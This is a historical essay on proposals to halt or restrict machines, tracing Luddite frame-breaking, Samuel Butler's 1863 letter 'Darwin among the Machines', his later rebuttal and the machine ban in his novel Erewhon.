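# Calls to Halt or Restrict Machine Intelligence, from Samuel Butler to Bill Joy

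## What counts as a call to halt machine intelligence, and where the idea came from

Since the 1860s, a few writers and scientists have argued that machines could one day match or outdo humans. Some have asked people to stop building such machines, limit the work, or destroy what already exists. The English writer Samuel Butler made the earliest well-known demand of this kind in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In 2000, the American computer scientist Bill Joy called for "relinquishment", his word for limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. Between 2023 and 2026, campaigners asked for a pause in the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

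Butler wrote some eighty years before the first electronic computers, so "machine intelligence" is a loose term here, covering what people expected machines to become as well as what they were. A call belongs to this history if its author objects to what machines may one day do by themselves. Someone who wants to ban power looms to protect weavers' wages has a different complaint, even if both complaints can lead people to smash machines.

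### Warnings, demands and proposals

A warning is a statement about what may happen, such as machines overtaking us. A demand is a statement about what people should do, such as stopping or limiting the work, or smashing the machines. A proposal adds who would do this, by what means, and how anyone would check that the others were complying (verification).

Both friends and critics of these writers tend to confuse warnings, demands and proposals, taking a forecast for a plea and a plea for a policy. The distinction matters because each can fail separately. A warning may be sound even if nobody knows how to act on it. A demand may be worth making on a rather shaky forecast if the harm would be large enough and little would be lost by stopping. And a proposal can collapse because people do not trust one another, even if they all accept the warning.

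Warnings are far more common than calls for a halt or restrictions. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) surveys writing about self-reproducing and evolving machines from the 1860s to the 1950s. Most of the writers it covers thought the rise of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable. Only the Czech playwright Karel Čapek engaged much with the idea that people might control how the machines reproduced. Butler and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal thought people could probably do this only by giving up technology altogether. The survey covers mostly English-language work, and much of it is fiction, which doesn't have to propose remedies. Even so, the writers offered very few remedies for the dangers they feared.

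The same four questions therefore apply to every case from 1863 onward: what the author feared, what he or she demanded, who would have enforced the demand, and what happened.

### Three arguments that recur

The succession argument is the claim that machines will surpass humans and replace them as the dominant kind of being on Earth. It follows a biological model, in which machines are like cats brought by ship to an island where ground-dwelling birds have thrived. The cats bear the birds no ill will, but they hunt better than the birds can hide, so the birds dwindle.

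The dependence argument is the claim that people will come to rely on machines so heavily that stopping them would be ruinous. Deep coal mines in the eighteenth century were a small-scale example, because they flooded without an engine to pump out the water. In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the historian Carl Griffin describes how striking miners near Newcastle smashed the pumping engines at some collieries in March 1789 to make sure that all work stopped. Those miners could go home afterwards, but a whole society that ran on its engines could not escape the consequences of stopping them.

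The competition argument is that no one will stop, because whoever stops falls behind those who go on. By 1816 the once huge cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia had almost no work left, which Griffin attributes to competition from Yorkshire, where manufacturers had more capital and more machines. An Essex clothier who refused machinery on principle would not have saved any jobs, because the orders would have gone to Yorkshire anyway.

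Of these, only the succession argument is in itself a reason to halt. The other two mostly explain why halting is difficult, and opponents of a halt use them at least as freely as advocates do. The dependence argument can also support a halt, though, because if stopping gets harder every year, that is a reason to stop early. And the competition argument is much weaker wherever somebody can restrict the rivals too, as the English machine-breakers tried to do.

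### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

English workers were breaking machines long before anyone called them Luddites. In 1675 weavers in Spitalfields, a poor part of London, rioted for four days against looms that let one man do nearly the work of twenty. The Luddites, who took their name from a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, were the most famous of many groups of machine breakers.

Their movement began among the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire. Many worked at home or in small shops, on frames rented from the hosiers, the merchants who employed them. According to Griffin, knitters in the village of Arnold entered workshops in February and early March 1811 and removed the jack-wires from the frames without breaking anything. They left the wires in local churches, to be returned when the hosiers agreed to fair prices, apprenticed labour and payment in cash instead of goods. The hosiers did not agree.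 On 11 March magistrates dispersed a crowd of protesting knitters in Nottingham, and that night some of the crowd destroyed about sixty frames at Arnold.

In the autumn the quarrel was over "wide" frames, which let employers replace men with lower-paid women. On 10 November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One of the attackers died of a gunshot, but the rest forced their way in and destroyed all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones intact.

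That restraint is hard to reconcile with the modern use of "Luddite" for a person who hates technology. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much of this wrecking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across dozens of villages, with no strike fund, could not easily enforce a stoppage by staying at home, but breaking the frames guaranteed that work would stop. Even where workers did oppose a new machine, he argued, they were defending their employment and their customary standard of living, including their freedom and dignity. His best evidence comes from Lancashire in 1778 to 1780, where crowds spared spinning jennies of up to twenty-four spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

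Hobsbawm probably overstated his case when he wrote that the East Midlands movement was not directed against new machinery at all, since the wide frames were a new grievance. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, where the movement spread in 1812, the main targets were shearing frames and power looms, which did displace skilled men. But on either reading, the quarrel was about pay, skill and control of the work. None of the grievances the two historians record concerns a machine that might think, reproduce or rule.

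The Luddites nonetheless had a workable proposal, which most later prophets of machine supremacy lacked. They objected to particular machines used in particular ways, and they enforced their demands themselves. Compliance was fairly easy to verify because knitting frames are bulky and villages are small. In a declaration of 1 January 1812, which the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces, the framework knitters also claimed that a charter from Charles II gave them the legal power to break offending frames.

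Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. The government deployed 12,000 troops, which Hobsbawm points out was more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsula in 1808. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, a special court at York sent seventeen men to be hanged in January 1813. Organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades gradually stopped after the repression, though isolated attacks continued into 1816.

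Breaking machines sometimes worked, but it only delayed their use, and only locally, where the neighbours sympathised. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept the spinning jenny out of general use there until the late 1780s. After a violent campaign in Wiltshire in 1802, all but the keenest manufacturers put off using two new cloth-finishing machines for several years. During the farm labourers' rising of 1830, rioters probably destroyed most of the threshing machines in the affected districts, and some farmers put their machines out in the open for the crowd to find.

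Hobsbawm also offers a reason why wider resistance was so weak. Employers tended to bring in machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful, so few people objected. By the time trade turned bad and most people had a motive to stop the machines, a new workforce was already running them, and the displaced hand-workers had no power over production. This is the dependence argument applied to economics rather than to thinking machines.

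### Machines that regulate themselves and machines that make machines

Another source of the fear of what machines might become was a class of devices that appeared to regulate themselves. The best known was the centrifugal governor, which James Watt adapted for the steam engine in the late 1780s. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. If it runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop, and the valve opens again. A person chooses the speed, but nobody has to stand at the valve to maintain it. A change in speed simply moves a lever that reverses the change, although it is easy to describe this as the engine noticing and correcting its own speed.

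Mechanical arithmetic was another case. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Charles Darwin went to one of the mathematician Charles Babbage's London soirées, where he saw a demonstration of Babbage's work on the Difference Engine, a calculating machine.

The idea's other root was the discovery that factories could make the machinery for more factories. The novelist and future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli visited Manchester in 1843, and the next year he sent the hero of his novel *Coningsby* to see the same sights. Disraeli describes the machine as a "supernatural slave", full of energy and free of passion, which is not degraded by its servitude. He asks why one should say that it does not live, when its breath makes the atmosphere of whole towns, it moves more regularly than a man, and the spindle sings like a girl at her work. Historians of the subject like to quote his remark that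 "the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines". He adds that the sight fills the mind with curious and even awful speculation.

Disraeli does not say what the speculation is. Coningsby does say that the machinery haunts his dreams, where he sees "cities peopled with machines" (quoted in The Victorian Web). But he calls Manchester the most wonderful city of modern times, and when awake he thinks about the new classes that industry was making rich and their place in the constitution. Disraeli demands nothing in the passage, and it would be a stretch to call it even a warning. He had the beginnings of a fear of machine minds that the Luddites lacked, but unlike them he had no proposal.

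His factory also fell short of self-replication, the ability of a machine, organism or program to make working copies of itself. A lathe could cut the parts of another lathe, but people still had to decide to build it, draw the plans, bring the iron and fit the pieces together.

### What Darwin added

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Butler, who had left England that autumn to farm sheep in New Zealand, read it soon after he arrived. On 20 December 1862 the *Press* of Christchurch printed his explanation of Darwin's theory, written as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. Darwin came across a copy and sent it to an English editor, hoping for a reprint and praising it for "so clear and accurate a view" of the theory. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) includes both the dialogue and Darwin's letter. Because the dialogue shows how Butler understood the theory,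 it is a better guide to what he did next than a modern textbook.

The believer begins by arguing that all plants and animals multiply so fast that, unchecked, any of them would overrun the world. Settlers brought cats to New Zealand, where the cats found plenty of food and no enemies, and the once-abundant quail grew scarce. The cats will go on multiplying until they run short of prey. Famine will then kill the weaker and less cunning ones and leave the strongest and smartest to breed. This is natural selection, and it works much like a farmer culling a flock to improve it.

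The believer's second premise is that offspring differ slightly from their parents and can pass some of those differences on. Any difference that helps its owner survive will therefore tend to spread. Darwin called the long-run result "descent with modification", meaning that living species are the altered descendants of earlier ones, and that a very few simple forms could have produced them all given enough time. The process doesn't require anyone to intend it. No species holds its position permanently, since one that is gaining ground in one part of the world may be losing it in another. The sceptic calls this horrid, and the believer replies that it is no more horrid than eating roast mutton.

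Darwin's readers could hardly avoid wondering what might one day displace human beings. To suggest that it could be a machine, they also needed the idea that machines have a line of descent. The American botanist Asa Gray came close to this idea in July 1860, in a review of Darwin for *The Atlantic*. In his analogy, variation corresponds to a man fitting a new rudder to an old boat. Owners keep the best boats for each purpose and let the others rot, and in time one primordial boat gives rise to the skiff, the sloop and the rest, while the intermediate kinds go extinct. *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies this as perhaps the first comparison in print between biological evolution and the development of technology.

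Gray meant the boats only as a simple illustration, and he noted its limit. "If boats could engender", he wrote, they would pass on their improvements as cattle do. Because they cannot, a shipwright does the copying and a buyer does the selecting. This difference matters to anyone who wants to halt a line of machines, because shipwrights, unlike breeding cats, could be persuaded to stop, at least in principle and for as long as boats need shipwrights. Disraeli's machine shops gave some reason to doubt that machines would always need people to build them. Butler took up that doubt in another letter to the *Press* in June 1863, six months after his dialogue.

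## Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines"

Butler was twenty-seven when the *Press* printed his letter on 13 June 1863. He was a clergyman's son with a Cambridge degree who had decided he could not conscientiously enter the Church. He wanted to study art, but his father strongly disapproved, so he went to New Zealand. By late 1860, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had set up a sheep run called Mesopotamia, some ninety miles from Christchurch. In *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue*, his biographer Jones (1912) quotes him recalling that he lived eighteen miles from the nearest human habitation and three days' ride from a bookshop.

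Butler signed the letter "Cellarius", a Latin version of his surname. When the *Press* ran a scornful article about his Darwin dialogue that January, he replied under another pseudonym, "A.M.", and attacked the dialogue to hide that he had written it. That quarrel was still going on in the paper when the machine letter appeared. It is therefore risky to take any one of his newspaper pieces as his settled opinion, and he later argued against the machine letter too.

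### A new kingdom of life

Butler starts from the speed of mechanical progress. He suggests that the simple machines (lever, wedge, inclined plane, screw and pulley) may all go back to the lever. From these, people had progressed to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of 1858, while animals and plants had developed far more slowly. He therefore treats machines as a new kingdom of life. In his account, vegetables had developed from minerals, animals had followed vegetables, and now a mechanical kingdom had appeared. He considered the machines of 1863 only its earliest and crudest members.

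A kingdom of life needs some way to evolve, but machines do not breed, as Asa Gray had pointed out about boats. Butler argues that human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people copy the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest. In a footnote he offers his tobacco pipe as evidence. The small knob under the bowl was once a broad, flat foot that kept the heat off the table, but it had shrunk to a useless remnant, like the rudimentary organs that reveal an animal's ancestry. He thinks such remnants are rarer in machines because human selection works faster than natural selection.

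Machines can progress without growing larger. Some of the lowest vertebrates were once much bigger than their better-organised descendants, and the watch is likewise a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. If everyone came to carry a watch, clocks might become extinct like the early reptiles.

Butler's account of clocks dying out is a fair description of change over time, but it leaves out the people making the choices. Clocks die out because people stop using them, and machines that survive by pleasing customers do not look much like future masters. Butler needs some reason to think that usefulness will turn into power. He begins to give one when he remarks, about machines that might reproduce, that man's "interest lies in that direction". Owners want machines that need less attention, so each of them may pay for a little more independence in the machine, even if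 nobody would have chosen the combined result.

### Humans as the machines' horses and dogs

Butler next asks what creature will succeed humans as the dominant one on earth, and he answers that people are building it. This is the first full statement of the succession argument. Engineers keep adding to the machines' "self-regulating, self-acting power", and he expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He doesn't explain how a device like Watt's governor could develop into a mind, though he allows "the course of ages" for it to happen.

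Butler predicts that the machines would be morally better than us as well as stronger. They would feel no jealousy, greed or guilt, because they would want nothing, and human attendants would feed and repair them. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler says we would probably live better this way than in our present wild state. He argues that humans treat their animals kindly on the whole, and that the machines would have even more reason to be kind, because they could not eat us and would need us to look after them and build their young.

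To show how strong such a need can be, Butler imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man dies while the country is cut off from foreign trade. He says the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines without people would be as badly off or worse.

The machines' kindness therefore depends on their need for humans, and Butler is inconsistent about how long that need would last. He first says that the reproduction of machines will always remain in human hands. A few lines later he admits that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since nothing would please people more than "a fertile union between two steam engines". He adds that machinery already helps to produce machinery, although he thinks mechanical courtship and marriage are very remote. If machines no longer needed humans to reproduce, his reason for expecting good treatment would disappear.

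### "War to the death"

Butler observes that every day more men spend their lives tending or improving machines, and he claims that no truly philosophical person can doubt that machines will one day rule. He writes that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", and calls for people to destroy every machine, without exception, and return to humanity's primeval condition.

The Luddites never called for destruction on this scale. They spared the frames they did not object to, but Butler has just traced all machinery back to the lever, which leaves no obvious point at which the destruction should stop. He names nobody to carry it out except "the well-wisher of his species", and he does not ask what would happen if one country destroyed its machines and its neighbours kept theirs. In the next paragraph he offers the subject to the Philosophical Society and promises to return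 to it at some indefinite date.

Butler's demand for war against the machines does not follow from his warning, either. He has just predicted that people will live more comfortably under the machines than they do now. His demand depends on a further premise, which many readers would accept but he never states, that it is worse to be a well-kept dog than a free but poorer human.

Butler expects the objection that destroying all machines is impossible. He answers that, if so, "the mischief is already done", because people who cannot destroy their machines are already slaves to them and no longer mind.

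This argument is too convenient because no reply could count against it. If people can destroy the machines, Butler says they should, and if they can't, he takes that as proof that he was right about them. He is also vague about what "impossible" means. The machines of 1863 could not have defended themselves, and the striking miners of 1789 had smashed their pumping engines. The real obstacle to destroying all machinery was that many people would have lost their work, their transport and much of their food.

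People can be ruined by losing something without being its slaves. Butler, who kept sheep for a living, says that people would die in great numbers without Britain's animals, yet he doesn't conclude that the animals are their masters. He also holds that machines depend on people at least as much as people depend on machines. If dependence were slavery, the machines would be slaves too. A slave has to serve someone else's purposes, and the men who tended engines in 1863 took their orders from employers.

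A more modest version of the dependence argument still holds. People who rely on machines too heavily to stop have lost some freedom, even if each step toward that reliance made sense at the time and nobody has become their master.

Even if people cannot destroy every machine, they might still be able to do without some of them. Butler allowed no exceptions, which made his demand very easy to reject, and he then treated the rejection as evidence that he was right.

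### Machines as limbs

Butler answered his own letter in an essay called "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken late-night meditation"), which the *Press* published on 29 July 1865. He was by then back in London, studying art. The writer of the essay claims to be under the influence of a single glass of hot whisky and water.

In this essay Butler says that a "previous correspondent" was wrong to "animalise" machines and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He argues that humans, unlike other animals, can deliberately alter their own limbs, because they have hands and because some ancestor picked up a stick and others copied him. The stick served as a support, then as a weapon and a lever, and he treats every invention since as another limb outside the body. An umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a pocket-book holds a man's memory, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that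 five hundred people can own at once.

If this is right, the 1863 demand to destroy every machine makes no sense, because there is no enemy to fight and destroying the machines would be closer to amputation than to liberation. Butler writes that, so far as anyone can tell, for millions of years no people has lived without mechanical appliances, and that a people without them would not be human. Some of his examples are worthless, since they rest on a settler's contempt for Aboriginal Australians and on the notion that the Chinese had stopped inventing, but his general point doesn't need them. On this view, nobody could return to a human condition before tools, because tools helped to make us human.

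The essay raises a different worry, perhaps jokingly, that if machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor. A man who can pay for a steamship passage can go from New Zealand to England when he likes, while "an invisible fatality" keeps the poor man's legs at home. Butler calls the Rothschild banking family the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen. This shifts the subject from what machines will do to who controls them, which also concerned the Luddites.

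The limb theory is most convincing for things that do nothing until somebody uses them, such as umbrellas and spectacles. It is weaker for the self-acting machines that had troubled Cellarius. Butler's list of a well-developed gentleman's limbs ends with a carriage, two horses and a coachman, who can refuse to drive. Whether a machine is a limb or a rival depends on whether it keeps doing what its owner wants. Butler gives no good reason, in 1863 or 1865, to think that machines must one day stop doing so or that they never will.

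### Other pieces, certain and doubtful

Butler's other writings on the theme are harder to identify, partly because he lost his own copies. In the preface he added to *Erewhon* in 1901, he remembered a second article on machines that the *Press* had printed "shortly after the first". In *Butler and Mesopotamia*, Primrose (1960) asked the newspaper whether anyone had searched its files for this article. The editor pointed to a letter of 15 September 1863 headed "From Our Mad Correspondent". Professor Joseph Jones (not the biographer Jones) had recently argued in *The Cradle of Erewhon* that Butler very likely wrote it. Butler's authorship is therefore probable, but he did not sign the letter with his own name or mention it by title in the preface.

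The article Butler remembered matches "Lucubratio Ebria" in content but the mad correspondent's letter in date. He said that the missing article treated machines "from a different point of view", eventually led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), and was the basis for a discussion in *Erewhon*. The novel does reuse the image of the train as a seven-leagued foot from "Lucubratio Ebria". After more than thirty years, Butler had most likely forgotten that the two pieces were two years apart.

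There is no such doubt about "The Mechanical Creation", which appeared in G. J. Holyoake's London paper *The Reasoner* on 1 July 1865. Butler said that he had rewritten and enlarged the 1863 letter for it. "Lucubratio Ebria", which takes the opposing view of machines, appeared four weeks later on the other side of the world. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, which follows the historian Bruce Mazlish on this point, Butler wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" first. If so, he wrote the warning, answered it and then returned to it, rather than beginning with a fear of machines and getting over it. He used both the warning and the answer in *Erewhon*.

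### How the letter came back

A printed copy of Butler's letter survives among Charles Darwin's papers at Cambridge University Library. The *Press* reprinted the letter in 1911 for the newspaper's fiftieth anniversary. Henry Festing Jones included it in *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* in 1912, ten years after Butler's death, and it appeared in another collection of his early writings in 1914.

The American critic Lewis Mumford discussed the letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), part of *The Myth of the Machine*. *darwin among the machines*, a blog post by a reader who discovered Butler through Mumford, reports that Mumford took the letter seriously except for its closing call to destroy the machines. This reading fits the letter fairly well, because Butler argues less for that call than for the rest, although he told Darwin in 1872 that he had first developed the whole theory "for mere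 fun".

In 1997 the historian of technology George Dyson took Butler's title for his book *Darwin Among the Machines: The Evolution of Global Intelligence*, which Bill Joy quoted in his essay of 2000. The blogger at Rough Type knew the letter mainly from Dyson's quotations before finding the full text, and mistakenly dated it to 1865. Osborne cites Dyson for the letter in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* and adds that Darwin was offended. That is hard to believe, since Darwin invited Butler to his house in May 1872, soon after *Erewhon* came out, and Butler wrote afterwards that he greatly enjoyed the visit. The Marginalian (2022) calls Butler a century and a half ahead of his time and brings him into a discussion of the algorithms that choose what people read and hear.

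## The ban on machines in Butler's Erewhon (1872)

Nine years after his letter to the *Press*, Butler published *Erewhon*, a satirical novel set in a country whose name is roughly "nowhere" spelled backwards. Butler recalled that the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote, and he also included the opposing case from "Lucubratio Ebria". In the letter he had called for people to destroy every machine but left the details to others. In the novel he imagines a country that outlawed most of its machines and fought a civil war over the decision.

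The narrator is a young Englishman who crosses a range of mountains from a colony much like New Zealand. Officials search him and find his watch. Their chief magistrate looks at it with hatred, then takes him to a museum of broken machinery, where he sees parts of steam engines, a railway carriage and a case of old clocks and watches, all apparently centuries old. The narrator gives up his watch to the collection and goes to prison. The Erewhonians live about as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century, and he cannot explain how they lost their railways. His best guess is that the coal and iron ran out.

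The Erewhonians destroyed their own machines after reading a tract by a professor of hypothetics, the Erewhonian study of imaginary situations. Written four or five hundred years before the narrator's visit (Butler gives both figures), the tract argued that machines would one day supplant the human race. An antiquary gives a copy to the narrator, who translates it, leaving out whatever he finds too obscure. Butler thus distances himself from the argument by attributing it to the professor and presenting it through a narrator who admits that he could not always follow it.

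### The professor's argument

The professor's case runs through three chapters of translation, the first headed *The Book of the Machines* and the other two *The Machines*. He digresses and repeats himself, but his argument can be reduced to six steps.

1. Consciousness once arose from matter that had none. The earth was at one time a hot ball with a cooling crust, and an observer who knew no science would have sworn that nothing conscious could come of it. He would have been wrong, so nobody can safely rule out some new kind of mind arising from machines.
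2. Present machines are harmless, but they are changing very fast. The professor fears none of the machines he knows. He sets a thousand years of mechanical progress against the twenty million years for which, he supposes, conscious beings have existed, and asks what machines will become if the world lasts another twenty million.
3. Machines already reproduce, through people. Red clover cannot reproduce without the help of the humble bee (the bumblebee), yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of the clover's system, and in the same way people are part of the machines'.
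4. People cannot give up machines altogether. If every tool, every rag of clothing, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics vanished at once, humans would be extinct in six weeks. That rules out total destruction, but people should still destroy as many machines as they can spare.
5. The change will be gradual and comfortable. At no point will the interests of people and machines clash openly, and most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing at a lower price. Few will resist.
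6. People must therefore act now, at great cost. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so a sudden end to steam would be like doubling the population with nothing more to feed it. The cost of waiting, the professor thinks, would be worse.

The first step shows that consciousness can arise, since it has arisen once, but not that it is likely to arise in steam engines. The professor tries to make this more plausible by pointing to signs of mind in plants. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window, and a fly-eating plant closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain. If this behaviour involves some consciousness, he argues, then the higher machines may have the germs of it too. If it does not, then people are descended from things with no consciousness at all, and conscious machines could likewise descend from unconscious ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks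 conscious machines are impossible, but it does not show how likely they are.

The argument from speed is stronger, because machines really had changed quickly. But they had mostly become better at jobs people wanted done, and to become rivals they would also have to change in some other way. The professor's best evidence of such a change is that a steam engine burns its own fuel, whereas a spade in effect runs on the food its user eats. He treats this as a great step towards life. He also cites the governor, and engines that oil themselves and signal to their attendants when they need something.

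The professor considers a sensible objection to the idea that machines reproduce, which is that a machine for making thimbles is not itself a thimble. He replies that few creatures directly produce their own likeness. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis and only then a butterfly, and most ants and bees never breed at all. He says a steam engine is less like one animal than like a city, in which special machines breed each part and a further department puts the parts together. This describes an engineering industry rather well, and it meets the difficulty that Asa Gray had noticed with his boats, since a thing can have a line of descent without copying itself. But a bee cannot decide to stop pollinating clover, and the professor is asking people to stop helping machines reproduce, so he cannot also hold that people's part in the process is as fixed as the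 bee's.

The tract improves most on the 1863 letter in its case for acting early. In the letter, Butler had treated people's inability to destroy their machines as proof that they were already slaves. The professor uses this dependence as a reason to halt soon, because the harm done by giving up machines has grown with the population and will presumably keep growing. But he doesn't compare how fast that harm is growing with how far away the danger is. He talks of what machines may become in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years. A generation with that much time might reasonably wait fifty years to see how the machines turned out, unless dependence on steam would by then have made stopping impossible, and he offers no figures that would settle the matter.

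### The objections he answers

The most natural objection is that machines serve people and go out of use when they stop being useful, so they must always remain our inferiors. The professor answers that a servant can become a master by stages too small to notice. Machines, he says, "serve that they may rule". This reply is weak because it implies that steam engines have a plan, but he also makes a better argument that doesn't require one. Machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so people do the struggling for them. An owner who uses inferior machines, or fails to replace old ones with better ones, falls behind his competitors and suffers for it, so owners will keep improving their machines even if they are entirely free to choose.

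This is the competition argument, which Butler had left out of the 1863 letter. It explains how a useful device that nobody fears could become impossible to stop. It is also an objection to any halt that covers only some of the competitors, a difficulty the professor does not discuss.

Others object that a machine has no will. The professor replies that people have none either. An engine driver seems free to stop his train whenever he likes, but he stops where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. He obeys because they provide him with food and warmth, and the engine likewise runs as long as somebody feeds it. If he did stop on a whim, that would only show that somebody had misjudged him or the forces acting on him. The professor sees that this may seem to make his appeal pointless, since people who have no choice can hardly choose to give up machines. He answers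 that people act only because they trust the same causes to produce the same effects, and that without this trust nobody would plough a field or throw water on a burning house.

Even if the professor is right that people lack free will, this adds nothing to what engines can do. The practical difference between the driver and the engine is that the driver can cope with the unexpected. The professor admits that an animal has "more provision for emergency" than a machine, and that a machine whose normal working is disturbed may go from bad to worse. He answers that machines are in their infancy and gain some new safeguard every day, so his reply about free will still depends on how fast machines improve. He responds only briefly to the hope that human moral influence will keep the machines in order, saying he doubts it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

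The last objection the professor sets out in *The Machines* is that life under the machines would be pleasant. Butler reuses the comparison with horses and dogs from his 1863 letter, but gives it to the professor's opponents. They say the machines will rule with a rod of iron but treat us well because they need us. They add that the revolution may be ten thousand or a hundred thousand years away, and that we should not envy our benefactors merely because they gain more from the bargain than we do. The professor despises these people but does not dispute their forecast, and most of the fifth step of his own argument, the slow and comfortable surrender, comes from their speech.

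The professor objects to accepting such a future, which he calls dishonourable. Butler had left this premise unstated in 1863, and the professor supports it only with a feeling. He says he shrinks from believing that anything will ever surpass his race as much as he would from believing that his remote ancestors were not human. If he could believe that of even one ancestor a million years ago, he would lose all self-respect. Yet he has already argued that the human body took its shape over many millions of years, and has used the theory of evolution to show that conscious machines are possible. If he means what he says about his ancestors, he cannot consistently use that theory.

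A reader can reject his reasoning and still share the feeling. But the feeling is a preference, and nothing in the tract would change the minds of opponents who have a different one.

### Two hundred and seventy-one years

The professor ends by asking the country to stop all mechanical progress at once and to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. He would prefer to go back another two hundred but accepts the need to compromise. He warns that anything less than three hundred years will be insufficient, but the Erewhonians settle on 271.

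The 271-year limit came out of a dispute over a type of mangle, a machine that presses washed linen, usually between rollers. Washerwomen used this type widely, and the parties argued for several years over whether to save it. They finally ruled that it was dangerous and set the limit at 271 years, which was just long enough to ban it.

Butler is mocking legislators here, but a rule based on age has a practical advantage. The professor had asked who could draw a line between machines and anything else. He considered a hen's eggshell a device for holding an egg, just as an egg-cup is a device for holding the shell. Officials could argue for ever about which devices might some day have thinking descendants, but a date is much easier to apply if good records exist. However, age is a poor guide to danger, so the rule bans harmless recent inventions and allows risky older ones.

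The professor wants the more advanced machines destroyed, even though he fears only what machines may become, because he sees them as the early forms from which the dangerous ones will come. A ban on new inventions should be enough to prevent that development, but destroying machines has a practical advantage that he does not mention. A country that has gone back 271 years would have to break its law for a long time before it got near the danger, whereas one that had only stopped inventing could reach it after a few violations.

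The ban on new inventions draws on one of the novel's main jokes, in which Erewhonians put people on trial for falling ill but give an embezzler sympathy and treatment from a "straightener", a kind of doctor for morals. Typhus is therefore a very serious crime, and the law treats anyone who improves a machine as suffering from it. The Erewhonians openly admit that this is a legal fiction. By the time the narrator arrives, offences are so rare that the authorities can be lenient about his watch, especially because they find his light hair attractive.

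The destruction of the machines had thrown the country into deep misery, and opponents of the ban had taken up arms. The civil war lasted many years and, by the Erewhonians' account, killed half the population. The anti-machinists won, and treated the machinists so severely that no opposition survived. During the war, on the advice of the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, the anti-machinists used every known improvement in weaponry and invented several new weapons. The same professors later stopped them from destroying the machines that remained. To win, the side that wanted to end mechanical progress had to speed it up, so the competition argument also applies within a single country.

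The victors also burned every treatise on mechanics and wrecked the engineers' workshops. About two hundred years before the narrator's visit, when no sane person wanted the old inventions back, scholars began to collect the surviving fragments and write treatises on how each machine had worked. They no more thought of using the machines than an English antiquarian thinks of using a flint arrowhead. By then the ban lasted because people had lost interest in breaking it, rather than because they didn't know how.

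The ban also lasted because no neighbouring country threatened Erewhon. Mountains cut it off, and the Erewhonians did not use gunpowder. Butler makes little of this as an argument about machines, but at the end of the novel the narrator, back in England, proposes to form a limited company to convert the Erewhonians. He thinks it would be madness to return over the mountains with missionaries, so he suggests sending a light gunboat up one of the rivers to carry Erewhonians off to work on the sugar plantations of Queensland, where the growers would instruct them in religion. The Erewhonians, who had given up so much to protect themselves from future machines, would have had little defence against the gunboat.

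### The machinate mammal

Only one Erewhonian made a serious attempt to answer the professor. He called man a "machinate mammal", an animal whose machines are part of his body. Unlike other animals, man has many detached limbs, some close at hand and others hundreds of miles away. In his view, a spade lengthens the digger's forearm, and a leg is only a better wooden leg than anyone can make. Butler took the argument from "Lucubratio Ebria".

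The critic repeats the essay's point that the rich have more limbs than the poor, and proposes classifying people by their horsepower. He thinks the difference explains why the poor look up to the rich, much as a dog looks up to a man, and sees nothing shameful in it.

The Erewhonian writer who defended machines as extra limbs had one serious fear, that they would make people's powers too equal. If weak people could live as well as strong ones, he thought, they would pass on their weakness, and the human body might dwindle until a man was "nothing but soul and mechanism". This fear is hard to reconcile with his claim that only millionaires have a full set of limbs, which implies that machines make people's powers less equal. He also expected some inventions to eventually help destroy the human body, which is odd given his view that machines are limbs.

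Butler doesn't explain why the Erewhonians rejected the critic's view. The narrator says only that people thought the professor had the better argument. The closest thing to a reason is the tract's passage about engines that burn their own fuel. The critic's examples are mostly things like spades, umbrellas and pocket-books, so he never quite answers the professor's point. But the professor also fails to answer the critic's point that a machine may become far more capable while still working for its owner. The professor still persuaded the country, and his side then won the war.

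### Whether Butler was in earnest

Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were an attack on Darwin, meant to show that his reasoning must be wrong if it could prove that steam engines would supplant humans. Butler was sorry about this and wrote to Darwin to explain. In the letter, which the Darwin Correspondence Project catalogues as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he calls the theory about machines "obviously absurd". He says he first worked it out for fun, then put it into the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd claim plausible by departing from scientific method. His intended target was the book he calls "Butler's analogy".

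The professor's argument quite closely resembles *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing its doctrines with what people already accept about nature. The bishop argues that we see with our eyes in the same way as we see with spectacles, so losing the body need not mean losing the person. The professor likewise calls the eye a machine, through which a "little creature" in the brain looks out. The bishop also holds that when much is at stake, a prudent person will act on quite a low probability. The professor admits that his parallel between machines and living things is incomplete, but asks whether it is not still close enough to make people uneasy and oblige them to act while they can.

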